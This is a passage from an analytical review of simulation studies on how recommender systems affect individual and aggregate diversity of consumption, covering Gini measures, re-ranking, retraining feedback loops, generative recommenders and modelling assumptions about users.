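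Popularity can strongly affect a user's independent choices. If G and τ are both 0.5, an item with 999 past purchases is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one with 99, ignoring noise and the rarity bonus. If the user's consumption becomes more uneven and G rises to 0.6, it is about 16 times as likely. Choosing popular items more often could then make the user's consumption still more uneven, so independent choices may create a feedback loop even without a recommender.

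This also affects the comparison between adoption rates. The recommenders learn partly from real histories, so their recommendations may reflect a jazz fan's taste better than the simulated fan's independent choices do. Some of the individual diversification on Last.fm may come from replacing a rule based on habit and popularity with one that uses more information about taste. Barlacchi and colleagues present the formula as a null model, a simple baseline for comparison, and say it is more realistic than a rule based only on popularity. That seems fair, but people who choose according to stable personal tastes might diversify less than the simulated users do when they start following recommendations.

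In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera criticise the wider practice of using one choice model for all simulated users, because it overlooks differences in what people like and how they decide.

### Recommending places in a city

Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026), in *The urban impact of AI*, found that each person's visits to restaurants, shops and other places can broaden while the population's narrow. They used records from the location-sharing app Foursquare for 1,083 people and 23,459 venues in New York. They trained on 210 days of visits and simulated the next 94, retraining weekly. For each simulated visit, they took the type of place from the real data and simulated the choice of venue.

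With all seven recommenders, the individual Gini fell as adoption increased. The aggregate Gini depended on the recommender:

- MultiVAE, a neural network that learns compact summaries of users' histories, had the strongest effect. At full adoption the individual Gini fell from about 0.2 to 0.09, while the aggregate Gini rose by 47% to 0.7.
- Matrix factorisation and UserKNN, which finds people with similar histories, also raised the aggregate Gini sharply. So did PGN, which combines UserKNN with popularity and distance.
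- LightGCN and a BPR model slightly reduced the aggregate Gini except at full adoption.
- ItemKNN reduced it by about 7% at full adoption.

The pattern was much the same in Tokyo. LightGCN concentrated consumption strongly in the Amazon study but hardly at all in New York unless everyone followed it. The difference may be because people in the city study could choose only nearby places of the right type, so the system could not send everyone to the same 20 venues.

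To explain the two trends, Mauro and colleagues looked at which venues people visited for the first time under MultiVAE. The most popular tenth of venues accounted for 33% of the links between people and venues in the training data, but 57% of the links to new venues at full adoption. This supports the explanation that people were trying more places, but often the same popular ones. However, the training data also include people's regular haunts, which might account for some of the difference. A comparison with the new places people tried without recommendations would be more convincing.

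The fall in the individual Gini also depends on what people do when they ignore the recommender. In this model they either return to a familiar place, favouring those they visit most, or explore a new one. The probability of exploring is 0.6 × S^−0.21, where S is the number of places the person already knows, so someone who knows 50 places explores about 26% of the time.

At full adoption this rule no longer applies, because every choice comes from the recommendations. The individual Gini may fall largely because people have stopped following their habits. If real people keep going to their usual café and consult an app only when they want somewhere new, recommendations would replace their exploration rather than their habits, and individual diversity might increase much less.

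### Separating retraining from the passage of time

Mauro and colleagues compared adoption rates at the end of the simulation, so their main results do not show whether diversity kept falling. A follow-up by Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, can show this. They measured visits over the previous three months, which avoids the problem of growing histories, and ran each of four recommenders twice, once with weekly retraining and once with training only at the start.

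The simulation covers three years of trips to food venues by 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of four US metropolitan areas. In the main runs, everyone always follows the recommendations. Towards the end, 21% to 71% of the venues received no visits from the simulated residents with retraining, compared with 5% to 30% without it. Retraining also raised the Gini coefficient of visits by 6% to 15%. In Boston, the share of unvisited venues levelled off within weeks when the system trained only once, but kept growing throughout the three years when it retrained.

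This is stronger evidence of a decline over time than the growing histories in the Amazon and Last.fm simulations, and the control runs show that retraining contributes to the decline. But full adoption probably exaggerates it. The retrained systems learn only from the previous four months, so a restaurant that nobody visits in that time drops out of the recommendations. If everyone follows the recommendations, nobody can rediscover it. Weng and colleagues found that more venues in Boston were visited at lower adoption rates.

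The study supports the claim that aggregate diversity falls, but it doesn't establish whether individual diversity rises. Its main measures cover which venues receive visits and whom people meet there, not how varied each person's visits are.

### Differences between people and variety within a person

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, measure how much users differ from one another separately from how varied each user's consumption is. They place each item on a line according to its genre, and each user at the point on the line they like most. Inter-user diversity is the variance of users' average genres. Intra-user diversity is the variance of genres within each user's consumption, averaged across users.

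If everyone consumes the same number of items, a standard result called the law of total variance gives

variance of all consumption = inter-user diversity + intra-user diversity

Individual consumption can therefore broaden while the population's narrows, but only if the differences between people shrink by more than the variety within each person's consumption grows. Suppose one user consumes items at −11 and −9 and another consumes items at 9 and 11. Inter-user diversity is 100 and intra-user diversity is 1, for a total of 101. If the first user switches to items at −6 and 4, and the second to items at −4 and 6, inter-user diversity falls to 1 and intra-user diversity rises to 25. Each person's range is wider, but the total has fallen to 26 because the two people's consumption has become more alike.

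These variances measure the distance between genres, not the number of items or how evenly consumption is spread over them. If everyone listens to the same two songs, one folk and one metal, variance can be high while the Gini coefficient is close to 1.

In the simulation, 1,000 users each consume one item per round for 100 rounds, without repeats. The catalogue starts with 10 items and gains five each round. An item's worth to a user is its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's preferred genre. Users have only a rough idea of quality and genre, so they combine their own impressions with information from the recommender. The recommender shows a number for every item, such as how many users or how many similar users have consumed it, rather than a short list of suggestions.

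Anwar and colleagues found that recommendations based on past consumption greatly reduced inter-user diversity (how much people's consumption differed) but had little effect on average intra-user diversity (the range of each person's consumption). The average changed little because it combined opposite changes. People with niche tastes consumed a wider range of genres, while people with mainstream tastes consumed a narrower one. Both groups moved towards popular items in the most common genres, which added variety for niche users but gave mainstream users more of what they already consumed.

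The ban on repeats may partly explain why the average changed so little. By the end, each user has consumed 100 of the 510 items, so nobody can narrow down to a few favourites.

The result also shows why a weaker filter bubble doesn't necessarily mean broader consumption. Anwar and colleagues define the filter bubble effect as inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity, so it is strong when people with different tastes consume different things and each stays within a narrow range. Recommendations based on past consumption weakened the effect, but mainly by making people's consumption more alike.

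They then tested two other algorithms. Binned consumption divides items into genre groups and shows how popular each item is compared with others in its group. It scores each item as (d − μ)/σ, where d is the number of times people have consumed the item, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for its group. A niche item with 30 plays can score higher than a mainstream one with 300 if 30 is unusually high for its genre. Binned consumption greatly increased intra-user diversity but reduced inter-user diversity compared with no recommendations, because it drew everyone to the most popular items in each genre. Each person consumed a broader range, but people's consumption became more alike, which comes closest to the diversity paradox.

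The other algorithm, skewed top pick, multiplies a user's estimate of an item's quality by |g|^δ, where g is the item's distance from the centre of the genre line, and then recommends the top 25% of items. With δ set to 1, the algorithm favours unusual genres, and in the simulations it increased both kinds of diversity. Mainstream users tried niche items on both sides of the centre, while niche users stayed close to their own tastes. When Anwar and colleagues made δ much larger, users began to ignore the recommendations.

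Binned consumption also served users better than skewed top pick. Compared with no recommendations, it led users to higher-quality items that suited their tastes less well. Overall, users did about as well with it as with the algorithms based on past consumption. With skewed top pick, users did only about as well as with no recommendations, because they chose lower-quality items.

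## Which algorithms and corrections slow the decline?

Two recommenders that predict people's tastes about equally well can affect aggregate diversity very differently. Jannach, Lerche and colleagues (2015), in *What recommenders recommend*, showed this in an early simulation that started with about 404,000 MovieLens ratings from 4,896 users. In each of 50 rounds, every user picked one film at random from a personal list of ten, and the simulation added a rating for it to the data the algorithm used for its next recommendations.

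The Gini coefficient of all ratings in the database started at 0.49. It rose strongly with a simple popularity ranking and with BPR, the factorisation model whose recommendations changed most in the simulation by Mansoury and colleagues. It fell with a nearest-neighbour filter and a content-based recommender, and most of the other algorithms raised it only slightly. BPR recommended almost every film to somebody in every round even as ratings became more concentrated on popular films, so measuring coverage alone would have missed the change. The effect of an algorithm also depended on the dataset. Funk-SVD, a form of matrix factorisation, slightly concentrated the MovieLens ratings but spread out a sparser set of film ratings from Yahoo.

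In *Exploring Longitudinal Effects of Session-based Recommendations*, Ferraro, Jannach and Serra (2020) ran a similar simulation for music services that base recommendations only on what a listener has played in the current session. Simulated listeners played 10 of 30 recommended tracks in each of 30 rounds, and the system retrained after every third round. With all four algorithms tested, the recommendations covered fewer tracks over time and became more concentrated. A single session reveals little about a person's taste, which may be why none of the algorithms increased diversity.

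Accuracy predicted these differences poorly. On listening data from Twitter, a nearest-neighbour method (SKNN) and a neural network (NARM) began with similar accuracy scores of 0.155 and 0.148. But the Gini coefficient of their recommendations started at 0.48 for SKNN and 0.60 for NARM, and NARM's then rose faster.

### Older and neural recommenders over 50 rounds

*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, May 2026) repeats this kind of test with newer algorithms. It compares simulations of eight algorithms and a popularity list on four datasets. In each of 50 rounds, every user chose one item at random from a list of 30, and the system retrained. The results are averages over five runs of each simulation.

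| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions at the start | Simulated share of the data after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | 887 | 822 | 52,764 | 46% |
| MovieLens-1M | 5,949 | 2,810 | 571,531 | 34% |
| Amazon Music | 10,631 | 8,594 | 104,546 | 84% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 8,485 | 8,462 | 300,017 | 59% |

The last column follows from the design, since each user adds one interaction per round. It shows that 50 rounds is a much stronger test on some datasets than others. On Amazon Music, most of the data the algorithms learn from by the end comes from choices they influenced.

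Aggregate diversity fell with nearly every algorithm on every dataset. The exception was NeuMF on MovieLens-100k, where it lowered the Gini coefficient throughout. RP3β, which recommends items by following links between users and items, increased diversity at first on Epinions and Amazon Music but later reduced it. The two neural models, NeuMF and Mult-VAE, generally kept the Gini coefficient relatively low, while simple linear models tended to concentrate consumption more. BPR again concentrated consumption strongly, especially on Epinions.

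NeuMF also did well in the 2025 simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, where it left the aggregate Gini about the same as without recommendations. But the model that concentrated visits most in the New York study by Mauro and colleagues was the same type as Mult-VAE. Neural models therefore can't be relied on to preserve diversity, and a platform would have to test its own model on its own data.

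Holzleitner and colleagues found some conflict between accuracy and diversity. On MovieLens-1M and Epinions, the two most accurate algorithms were iALS, a matrix factorisation method, and EASE, a linear model, but both recommended relatively few of the available items. NeuMF recommended many more, but its accuracy was medium at best. Mult-VAE and a nearest-neighbour filter, however, recommended many of the items with medium to high accuracy.

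These accuracy scores are hard to interpret in later rounds because of the confounding that Chaney and colleagues described. In every round, Holzleitner and colleagues tested each algorithm on a random 20% of the data, which included choices from that algorithm's own earlier lists. An algorithm's measured accuracy may therefore rise even if it has learned nothing new about what people like.

The results for iALS also show why average popularity can't be used as a measure of diversity. On MovieLens-1M and Epinions, iALS recommended few blockbusters, which kept the average popularity of its recommendations low, but it also avoided the most obscure items and favoured those of middling popularity.

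### Changing the list before users see it

Re-ranking reorders the algorithm's list before users see it, without changing the algorithm. This affects the feedback loop because users choose from the reordered list. If re-ranking shows an obscure song to a few listeners and they play it, those plays enter the training data, and the algorithm may later recommend the song without re-ranking.

Holzleitner and colleagues tested two re-ranking methods over the 50 rounds. The first, xQuAD, divides the catalogue into popular items, which together account for 80% of interactions, and a "long tail" of everything else. It then gives long-tail items a better chance of a high place. The second, calibration, brings the mix of popular and obscure items in a user's list closer to the mix in that user's history. Both methods have a weight w, between 0 and 1, that sets how far the re-ranking may depart from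 the original order.

A simplified example shows why the weight matters. Suppose an item's new score is (1 − w) times its predicted relevance plus w times a bonus for obscurity. A hit song has a relevance of 0.9 and no bonus, while an obscure song has a relevance of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.5. When w is 0.2, the hit still ranks higher, scoring 0.72 to the obscure song's 0.58. When w is 0.6, the obscure song ranks higher, scoring 0.54 to the hit's 0.36.

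In the simulation, only weights of 0.6 and 0.8 had a notable effect. At these weights, both methods lowered the average popularity of the items BPR and EASE recommended on MovieLens-1M, and the effect lasted for all 50 rounds. xQuAD was often better than calibration at getting long-tail items into users' recommendations. This makes sense because calibration only tries to preserve each user's existing mix, so a user who has chosen only popular items will keep getting popular items.

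On Epinions, both methods often had little effect, even with high weights. Holzleitner and colleagues conclude that sparse datasets need other corrections. The effect may have been small because a re-ranker can only promote items that the algorithm has already selected as candidates, and reordering them changes little if nearly all of them are popular.

This is good evidence that re-ranking can have a lasting effect on which items people see. It is weaker evidence about aggregate diversity, because the paper reports how re-ranking affects average popularity, long-tail exposure and fairness between popular and unpopular items, but not how it affects the Gini coefficient. The paper also gives no accuracy figures for the re-ranked lists, so it is unclear how much a weight of 0.6 or 0.8 reduces accuracy.

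Ferraro and colleagues did measure both concentration and accuracy. They tested two simple rules in their music simulation:

- The general rule moves a track down by 10 × log(number of times the system recommended it before). If the logarithm is to base 10, a track with 1,000 earlier recommendations drops 30 places and one with ten drops 10 places.
- The personal rule moves a track down by ten places for each time the listener has already played it in the session.

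The general rule slowed the rise in concentration for every algorithm except CAGH, which recommends only the greatest hits of similar artists. This exception fits the idea that re-ranking needs some less popular candidates. Under the personal rule, concentration levelled off for SKNN and for GRU4REC, a neural network, and the number of different tracks they recommended stopped falling. This may be because most listeners have already played the biggest hits, so a rule against repeats pushes hits down for nearly everyone. The personal rule did little for NARM, whose recommendations were less personalised to begin with.

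Neither rule reduced accuracy. Precision and recall stayed at about 0.11 for GRU4REC and rose from about 0.13 to as much as 0.16 for SKNN. This may not hold for other products, since a rule against repeats suits a music session better than a shop where people reorder coffee every month.

### Recommenders that produce items as codes

Most recommenders give each item its own identity and compute a score for it. Newer generative recommenders produce an item as a short sequence of codes, much as a language model produces a sentence one word at a time. The most common way of assigning these codes has three steps:

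1. The system turns an item's title and description into a list of numbers, so that items with similar descriptions get similar lists.
2. It compares this list with a set of reference lists (256, for example) and picks the closest. The number of that reference list becomes the item's first code.
3. It subtracts the reference list from the item's own list and compares what is left with a second set of reference lists, which gives the second code. Repeating this gives a third.

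The first code therefore describes an item roughly, and later codes add detail. A black stapler might be 41–7–200, a red stapler 41–7–13 and a hole punch 41–90–5. To recommend an item, the model reads the codes of the items a user has bought and predicts a first code, then a second that fits the first, and then a third. It then looks up the item these codes represent.

This could raise or lower diversity. If many people buy the black stapler, the model becomes more likely to start with code 41, which also makes it more likely to recommend the hole punch, since the two share that code. But if the model stops producing code 41, every item that starts with it disappears from the recommendations at once.

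*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulation called RecLoop. It compared two generative recommenders, TIGER and OneRec, with two sequential ones, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, which predict a user's next purchase by scoring whole items. The users were language-model agents, each with a profile based on a real Amazon customer's history. About 5,000 agents shopped for office products and about 20,000 for toys and games. In each of 15 cycles, each agent saw five products and chose one, and the recommender then retrained.

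| Measure | SASRec | Mamba4Rec | TIGER | OneRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Jaccard index of users' lists, office products, last cycle | 0.223 | 0.138 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| Average Jaccard index of users' lists, toys, last cycle | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.057 |
| Gini coefficient of exposure, toys, first and last cycle | 0.598 to 0.907 | 0.569 to 0.760 | 0.933 to 0.970 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

On office products, the generative models kept users' lists more distinct. A Jaccard index of 0.223 means two users' lists of five shared nearly two products, while 0.064 means they shared fewer than one. The variety of product categories in each user's list fell in most cases, most sharply in the early cycles with the sequential models. With OneRec on toys, however, variety among the narrower categories stayed at about one and a half times its first-cycle level.

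Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. For aggregate diversity, their figures support this only on office products, where the Gini coefficient ended at 0.966 with OneRec and 0.993 with SASRec. On toys, both generative models ended with more concentrated exposure than either sequential model. OneRec's Gini coefficient hardly rose there, but it started at 0.903, and OneRec ended with the most similar lists of the four models.

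On toys, TIGER had both the highest Gini coefficient and the lowest similarity between users. This is possible because users can receive different products even when all the recommendations come from a small part of the catalogue. Suppose a system gave every user five random products from the same 358, out of a catalogue of 11,924. The Gini coefficient would be 0.97, because 97% of the catalogue would never appear, but two users' lists would rarely overlap, and the average Jaccard index would be only about 0.007.

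### Narrowing inside the codes

Yang and colleagues also measured which codes the models produced. With TIGER on office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last. They measured the variety of codes in each user's list with entropy, which is 0 when all the codes are the same and rises as they become more varied and evenly used. For TIGER, entropy fell by 54% for the first code, 40% for the second and 13% for the third. The model still recommended different staplers but had largely stopped recommending other kinds of product. For OneRec, entropy fell by 18%, 19% and 13%.

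The way the system creates the codes (tokenization) can affect how much variety remains. Yang and colleagues tried codes based on purchase patterns instead of descriptions, so that products bought by the same people got similar codes. On office products, this left TIGER using far fewer distinct codes at the most detailed level by the end. Yang and colleagues suggest that purchase patterns carry popularity bias into the codes. But the change made little difference to OneRec on office products, and on toys OneRec kept more variety at the more detailed levels with the purchase-based codes.

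Larger models used more of the available codes. After 15 cycles on toys, a version of OneRec with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) still used 129, 241 and 233 of the 256 codes at the three levels. A version with 0.5 billion used 63, 119 and 70. The difference was smaller on office products. Using more codes should make it easier to recommend unusual products, but this comparison did not measure how evenly the larger model spread its recommendations.

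Each agent had to choose one of the five recommended products (an adoption rate of 1), so even an agent who disliked all five added a purchase to the training data. This probably exaggerates the decline, as in the full-adoption runs by Weng and colleagues. The results also mainly concern exposure. In this simulation, a product that nobody sees can't sell, but agents could still spread their purchases more or less evenly over the products they did see. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. They did not test any correction designed to increase diversity. It is also uncertain whether language-model agents choose as people do.

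### Keeping human choices in the data

Platforms also use language models to write user profiles, generate extra training data or choose the final recommendations. In *Echoes in the Loop*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) built the EchoTrace framework to test what happens when these outputs feed back into the training data. They tested one system for each use on data from MovieLens, Amazon Books and the review site Yelp. They divided the later part of each dataset into five periods and retrained the system after each one.

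The parameter α is the share of new interactions that come from recommendations. When α is 1, the simulation adds all the system's recommendations to the training data as if users had consumed them. When α is 0.5, half of the new interactions are items that the same users really consumed.

Park and colleagues measured popularity bias by comparing the average popularity of recommended items with that of the items people consumed. The systems that used language models for profiles or extra data favoured popular items from the start. The system in which a language model chose the recommendations did not, and its recommendations were sometimes slightly less popular than the items people chose themselves. But between 4% and 13% of its recommendations were items that did not exist, and Park and colleagues suspect that these made its output look more diverse than it was.

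The popularity gap kept growing over the five periods when α was 1. With α at 0.5, the biases remained but were generally weaker. This suggests that human choices slow the reinforcement of popular items without stopping it.

Part of the growth may be automatic. Park and colleagues define an item's popularity as its number of interactions in the training data, which gets larger every period. If they updated these counts each period, and a hit had 100 interactions while an obscure book had 10, doubling both counts would widen the gap from 90 to 180 even if the system's recommendations stayed the same. Holzleitner and colleagues allowed for this by calculating how fast popularity would grow with random recommendations, and found that it grew much faster than that in their simulation. Park and colleagues do not report the Gini coefficient, so their results show a stronger preference for popular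 items but not how far aggregate diversity fell.

Human choices had a clearer effect on accuracy. By the last period on MovieLens, the system that used a language model to choose recommendations found up to 6% fewer of the items people really consumed when α was 1, but 24% more when α was 0.5. Park and colleagues also identified the item in each user's history that received the most attention from the model. This item was one of the system's own earlier recommendations for 86% to 92% of users when α was 1, compared with 45% to 65% when α was 0.5.

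A real platform can't set α directly, because α depends on how often people choose for themselves. But the platform could make independent choices easier with better search, or record them separately. The human choices in this simulation came from a fixed log, so they couldn't change in response to the recommendations as real users' choices might.

### Discounting popularity during training

Fleder and Hosanagar's discounted filter adjusted scores after counting purchases, and it removed most but not all of the rise in concentration. Jannach and colleagues made a similar correction earlier, while BPR was learning. BPR repeatedly takes an item a user has consumed and one the user has not, and adjusts itself to score the consumed item higher. Popular items have more consumers, so they appear as the consumed item more often, and BPR learns to rank them highly for everyone. The modified version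 picks a user's less popular items more often, which teaches the model more about what distinguishes that user from others.

At a moderate setting on MovieLens, the average popularity of the recommended films fell by about 10%, and precision and recall fell by about 5%. A somewhat stronger setting reduced the Gini coefficient of the recommendations by nearly 10%, with another slight loss of accuracy. Jannach and colleagues also reduced concentration by training Funk-SVD for longer than was best for accuracy.

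However, they ran their 50-round simulation only with the original algorithms. The modified BPR might keep its advantage, since each round would add fewer ratings of popular films. But the setting that worked at the start could become too weak as new ratings accumulated.

### Reweighting choices the system influenced

Reweighting gives some records more influence on training than others, which can reduce the effect of choices that the recommender probably caused. In the earlier example of 60 folk fans and 40 jazz fans, half of all plays in each round came from the recommendation at the top of the screen. If the service identified those 50 plays and gave them no weight, 30 folk plays and 20 jazz plays would remain, the same ratio as the listeners' true preferences.

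That would correct the service's estimate of what people like, but it wouldn't necessarily make listening more diverse. Folk would still have more plays, so a service that showed everyone the most popular genre would still show folk. Diversity would increase only if the service used the corrected estimate to recommend jazz to jazz fans. Reweighting also requires some independent choices, because if everyone always followed the recommendation, removing the influenced plays would leave no data.

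### Deliberate exploration

Deliberate exploration means recommending items to learn about them, even when other items have higher predicted scores. In *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) simulated a new platform whose users all agree on which creators are best. The platform recommends one creator at a time, and a user follows a creator only if that creator is better than everyone the user already follows. So a user who sees the best creator first will never follow the second best.

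Jaoua and colleagues propose splitting users into equal groups and showing each group a different ordered pair of creators in the first two steps. With three creators and 60 users, there are six possible pairs, each shown to ten users. After two steps, the best creator has 40 followers, the next has 30 and the last has 20. The usual algorithm then makes the recommendations, starting from a correct ranking instead of one produced by early luck.

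Each setting was run 20,000 times for 1,000 steps. With a short, balanced comparison at the start, each creator ended up at least as high in the popularity ranking as their quality deserved in at least 80% of runs. For the least fortunate creator, the figure was only 57% with popularity-based recommendations alone and 58% with random ones. The balanced start therefore helped much more than random exploration, which made very little difference. Users ended up following creators who were about as good as before.

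This improves fairness, not aggregate diversity. A fair result can still be very unequal, because the best creator is supposed to have the most followers. As in the ten-song example, learning more about quality is likely to spread consumption out only if people's tastes differ.

The method would need 9,900 groups of users to cover every ordered pair of creators on a platform with just 100. In tests with MovieLens data, it helped less when the existing records contained a strong bias, so it suits new platforms better than established ones.

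### How few corrections researchers have tested over time

Stoecker and colleagues searched for corrections that researchers had tested over repeated retraining or in live experiments. Only 24 of the 347 records they found qualified, and two of those did not concern recommenders. Six changed the model's training objective, five reweighted the training data and three altered the finished recommendations. The rest used various other methods.

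Even these studies contain little evidence about diversity. Thirteen of the 24, including three of the five on reweighting, measured only performance, such as how often people clicked. Stoecker and colleagues name only three that used the Gini coefficient, including the music simulation by Ferraro and colleagues.

Testing a correction in a single round can be misleading. Stoecker and colleagues cite a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues in which a social network recommended new connections and corrected its recommendations for fairness. The corrections improved fairness overall, but minority groups were still at a disadvantage in the long run because the majority's early lead in connections kept bringing it new ones.

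## How far do the results depend on the way users are modelled?

In the simulations by Jannach and colleagues and by Holzleitner and colleagues, users picked at random from a short list of recommendations. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, customers could ignore the recommendation and buy something else they knew about, or nothing. Differences like this affect how much a simulated recommender concentrates consumption, because the system also learns from the choices users make independently.

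Chaney (2021), in *Recommendation System Simulations*, argues that a model will overstate a recommender's influence if its users have no other way to reach items. Real people also find items through search engines, promotions and friends. Chaney cites an observational study that estimated that at least 75% of product browsing on Amazon would probably happen without recommendations.

That estimate doesn't imply an adoption rate of 25%, because people often accept recommendations for things they would have chosen anyway. In the two-product model with p = 0.7 and η = 0.5, half of all purchases follow the recommendation while white is ahead, but only 15% (0.5 × 0.3) go to a different product from the one the customer would have bought alone. A high adoption rate can therefore have a modest effect on each purchase if the recommendations resemble what people would choose themselves.

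The table compares the assumptions in some of the main studies, including *Simulating the Impact of Recommender Systems* (Hazrati, Elahi and Ricci, 2020), which directly tested how much users' knowledge of the catalogue matters.

| Study | Choices without recommendations | What users know | Do tastes change? | Repeats? | New arrivals | Can users refuse the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleder and Hosanagar | Products near their taste, or nothing | About 6 of 50 products at first | No | Yes, in the main runs | None | Yes |
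| Chaney and colleagues | None | Nearly everything about every item | No | No | Items | Only by choosing lower in the list |
| Mansoury and colleagues | None | Only the list | Not modelled | No | None | No |
| Hazrati and colleagues | Items with high predicted ratings | 200 to 5,000 items | No | No | Users | Yes |
| Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) | Habit, popularity and chance | A personal set of items | Habits do | Yes | None | Yes, unless η is 1 |
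| Mauro and colleagues | A familiar place or a new one | Suitable places nearby | Habits do | Yes | None | Yes, unless η is 1 |
| Anwar and colleagues | Own estimates of quality and genre | A rough idea of every item | No | No | Items | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | None | Only the list | Yes | Yes | Items, in some runs | Yes, by not clicking |

Some of these assumptions limit how concentrated consumption can become, whatever the recommender does. If each user consumes k of n items without repeating any, no item can receive more than 1/k of all consumption, and the Gini coefficient can't exceed 1 − k/n. For Anwar and colleagues, whose users end up with 100 of 510 items, the ceiling is 0.80. If users could repeat items, they could all consume the same one every time, and the Gini could come close to 1. Chaney points out that real repeat consumption usually lies between these extremes, since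 people still enjoy an item the second time, but less than the first.

New items can raise the Gini even if nobody changes their habits. If 100 items are equally popular and the catalogue gains 25 that nobody has consumed yet, the Gini rises from 0 to 0.2. It falls again only if people start consuming the new items.

Changing how users are assumed to behave without recommendations can even reverse a result. Winecoff and colleagues describe a simulation by Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar (2020) whose users are unsure what they will like and differ in how much they avoid risk. Without recommendations, each user's consumption narrowed over time. Recommendations prevented this narrowing but also made users more alike. The study by Chaney and colleagues could not show this benefit because its users were already well informed.

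### Users who know more of the catalogue

Hazrati and colleagues started their simulations from real ratings: 943 people's ratings of 1,682 films from MovieLens, and a much sparser set of Kindle book ratings. By the end of the period they studied, the Kindle data contained 29,059 ratings from 18,764 people, or about 1.5 each. They simulated four months for films and ten for books, and retrained the recommender every month.

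Before each choice, the model builds the user's awareness set from items that are popular, have a high predicted rating for that user, or both. The recommender then adds ten items to the set. An item's value is its predicted rating, doubled if the recommender added it. The user then chooses according to the exponential formula.

For the Kindle data, Hazrati and colleagues tried awareness sets of 500 to 5,000 books. Larger sets consistently lowered the Gini coefficient and brought it closer to the value for people's actual choices. The size of the awareness set affected diversity more than the choice of recommender did. With the largest sets, the five recommenders produced more similar results.

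This happens partly because a larger awareness set works like a lower adoption rate. Suppose every book has a predicted rating of 4. Doubling the value of a recommended book makes it e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to be chosen as any other known book. The ten recommended books together then receive 52% of choices if the user knows 500 other books, but 10% if the user knows 5,000. A larger set also gives users more books to choose from independently. Because the experiment changes both the adoption rate and the number of known books, it doesn't show how much diversity would rise if people knew more books but followed recommendations as often.

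The formula also helps to explain why, surprisingly, recommending the items with the highest average ratings concentrated choices more than recommending the most popular ones. Hazrati and colleagues explain that users liked the highly rated items better and so accepted them more often. Doubling a recommended item's value exaggerates this difference. It makes an item with a predicted rating of 4.5 about 90 times as likely to be chosen as before, but one with a rating of 3.5 only about 33 times. If the model instead added the same amount to every recommended item's value, as Fleder and Hosanagar's does, both items would get the same boost, and the gap between the two lists would probably be smaller.

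A personalised system has no history from which to recommend anything to new users. In this simulation, new users therefore chose only from their awareness sets, which spread their choices out, whereas bestseller and top-rated lists reached everyone. The personalised recommenders produced more diverse choices overall, but some of this advantage came from users who received no recommendations. A shop that showed new users a bestseller list would lose some of that advantage.

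### Users who accept whatever they see

Simulated users who follow recommendations blindly can also give a misleading picture of which items people consume. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) starts from two seemingly conflicting findings about YouTube. Researchers found that automated accounts following its recommendations reached increasingly extreme videos, but records of real people's browsing suggested that recommendations were not the main way people reached such videos.

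The model has 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. The two extreme topics have 75 items each, and each appeals strongly to only a few users. A nearest-neighbour filter shows a user 20 items they have not consumed. The user then picks one, either completely at random or with a probability proportional to the item's value to them. All users choose by value while the system collects its initial data, so the two versions differ only in how the tested users choose.

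When users picked at random, they saw more and more of both extremes, whatever they started with. For those who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps, compared with 12.5% of the catalogue. A plausible reason is that fans of niche content have very similar histories, so the filter treats them as close neighbours and keeps recommending their favourites to anyone whose history partly resembles theirs.

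When users chose by value, those who started with a centrist item rarely saw or chose extreme ones. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared each topic's share of consumption with the share it would have if users could choose by value from the whole catalogue. Extreme topics did not exceed that share in any group. On average, the recommender therefore reduced the consumption of extreme content, although an audit using blind accounts would have found the opposite.

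The effect depends on how few people want the content rather than on its politics, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues expect that it could apply equally to videos about Japanese carpentry. Random users might therefore make a recommender look better for niche items than it is. Chaney's warning about missing alternatives suggests an error in the other direction, so it isn't safe to treat simulations with blind users as a worst case for diversity.

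Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested only one set of parameters and compare their model to an existence proof. The model shows that a simple, reasonable set of assumptions can produce both findings about YouTube, but it doesn't establish that this is what happens there. They did not measure aggregate diversity.

### When simple users are good enough

A simulation can be useful even if its users are unrealistic. Winecoff and colleagues contrast two kinds of model. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay to forecast the effects of a proposed dam, so the model had to reproduce the bay's actual currents. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation looks nothing like a real city. It needs only enough detail to show that a preference about one's neighbours can by itself divide a population into separate areas.

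Most simulations of recommenders resemble Schelling's model more than the model of the bay. Ekstrand similarly argues in *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) that two real services differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one feature, while two simulated services can differ in that feature alone. A study can also use simple users deliberately. According to Hazrati and Ricci, *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) varied how strongly simulated users preferred popular items to see the effect of that preference.

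This defence requires internal validity, meaning that the outcome changed because the modeller changed the rule. In a simulation the modeller controls everything else, but can still make mistakes. Lucherini and colleagues warn that an error in the code can go unnoticed because it produces a plausible graph instead of a crash. When they rebuilt the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, they could not tell from the published description whether a new item stayed in a user's list or appeared there only once. Winecoff and colleagues report that replicating that study and one other took months.

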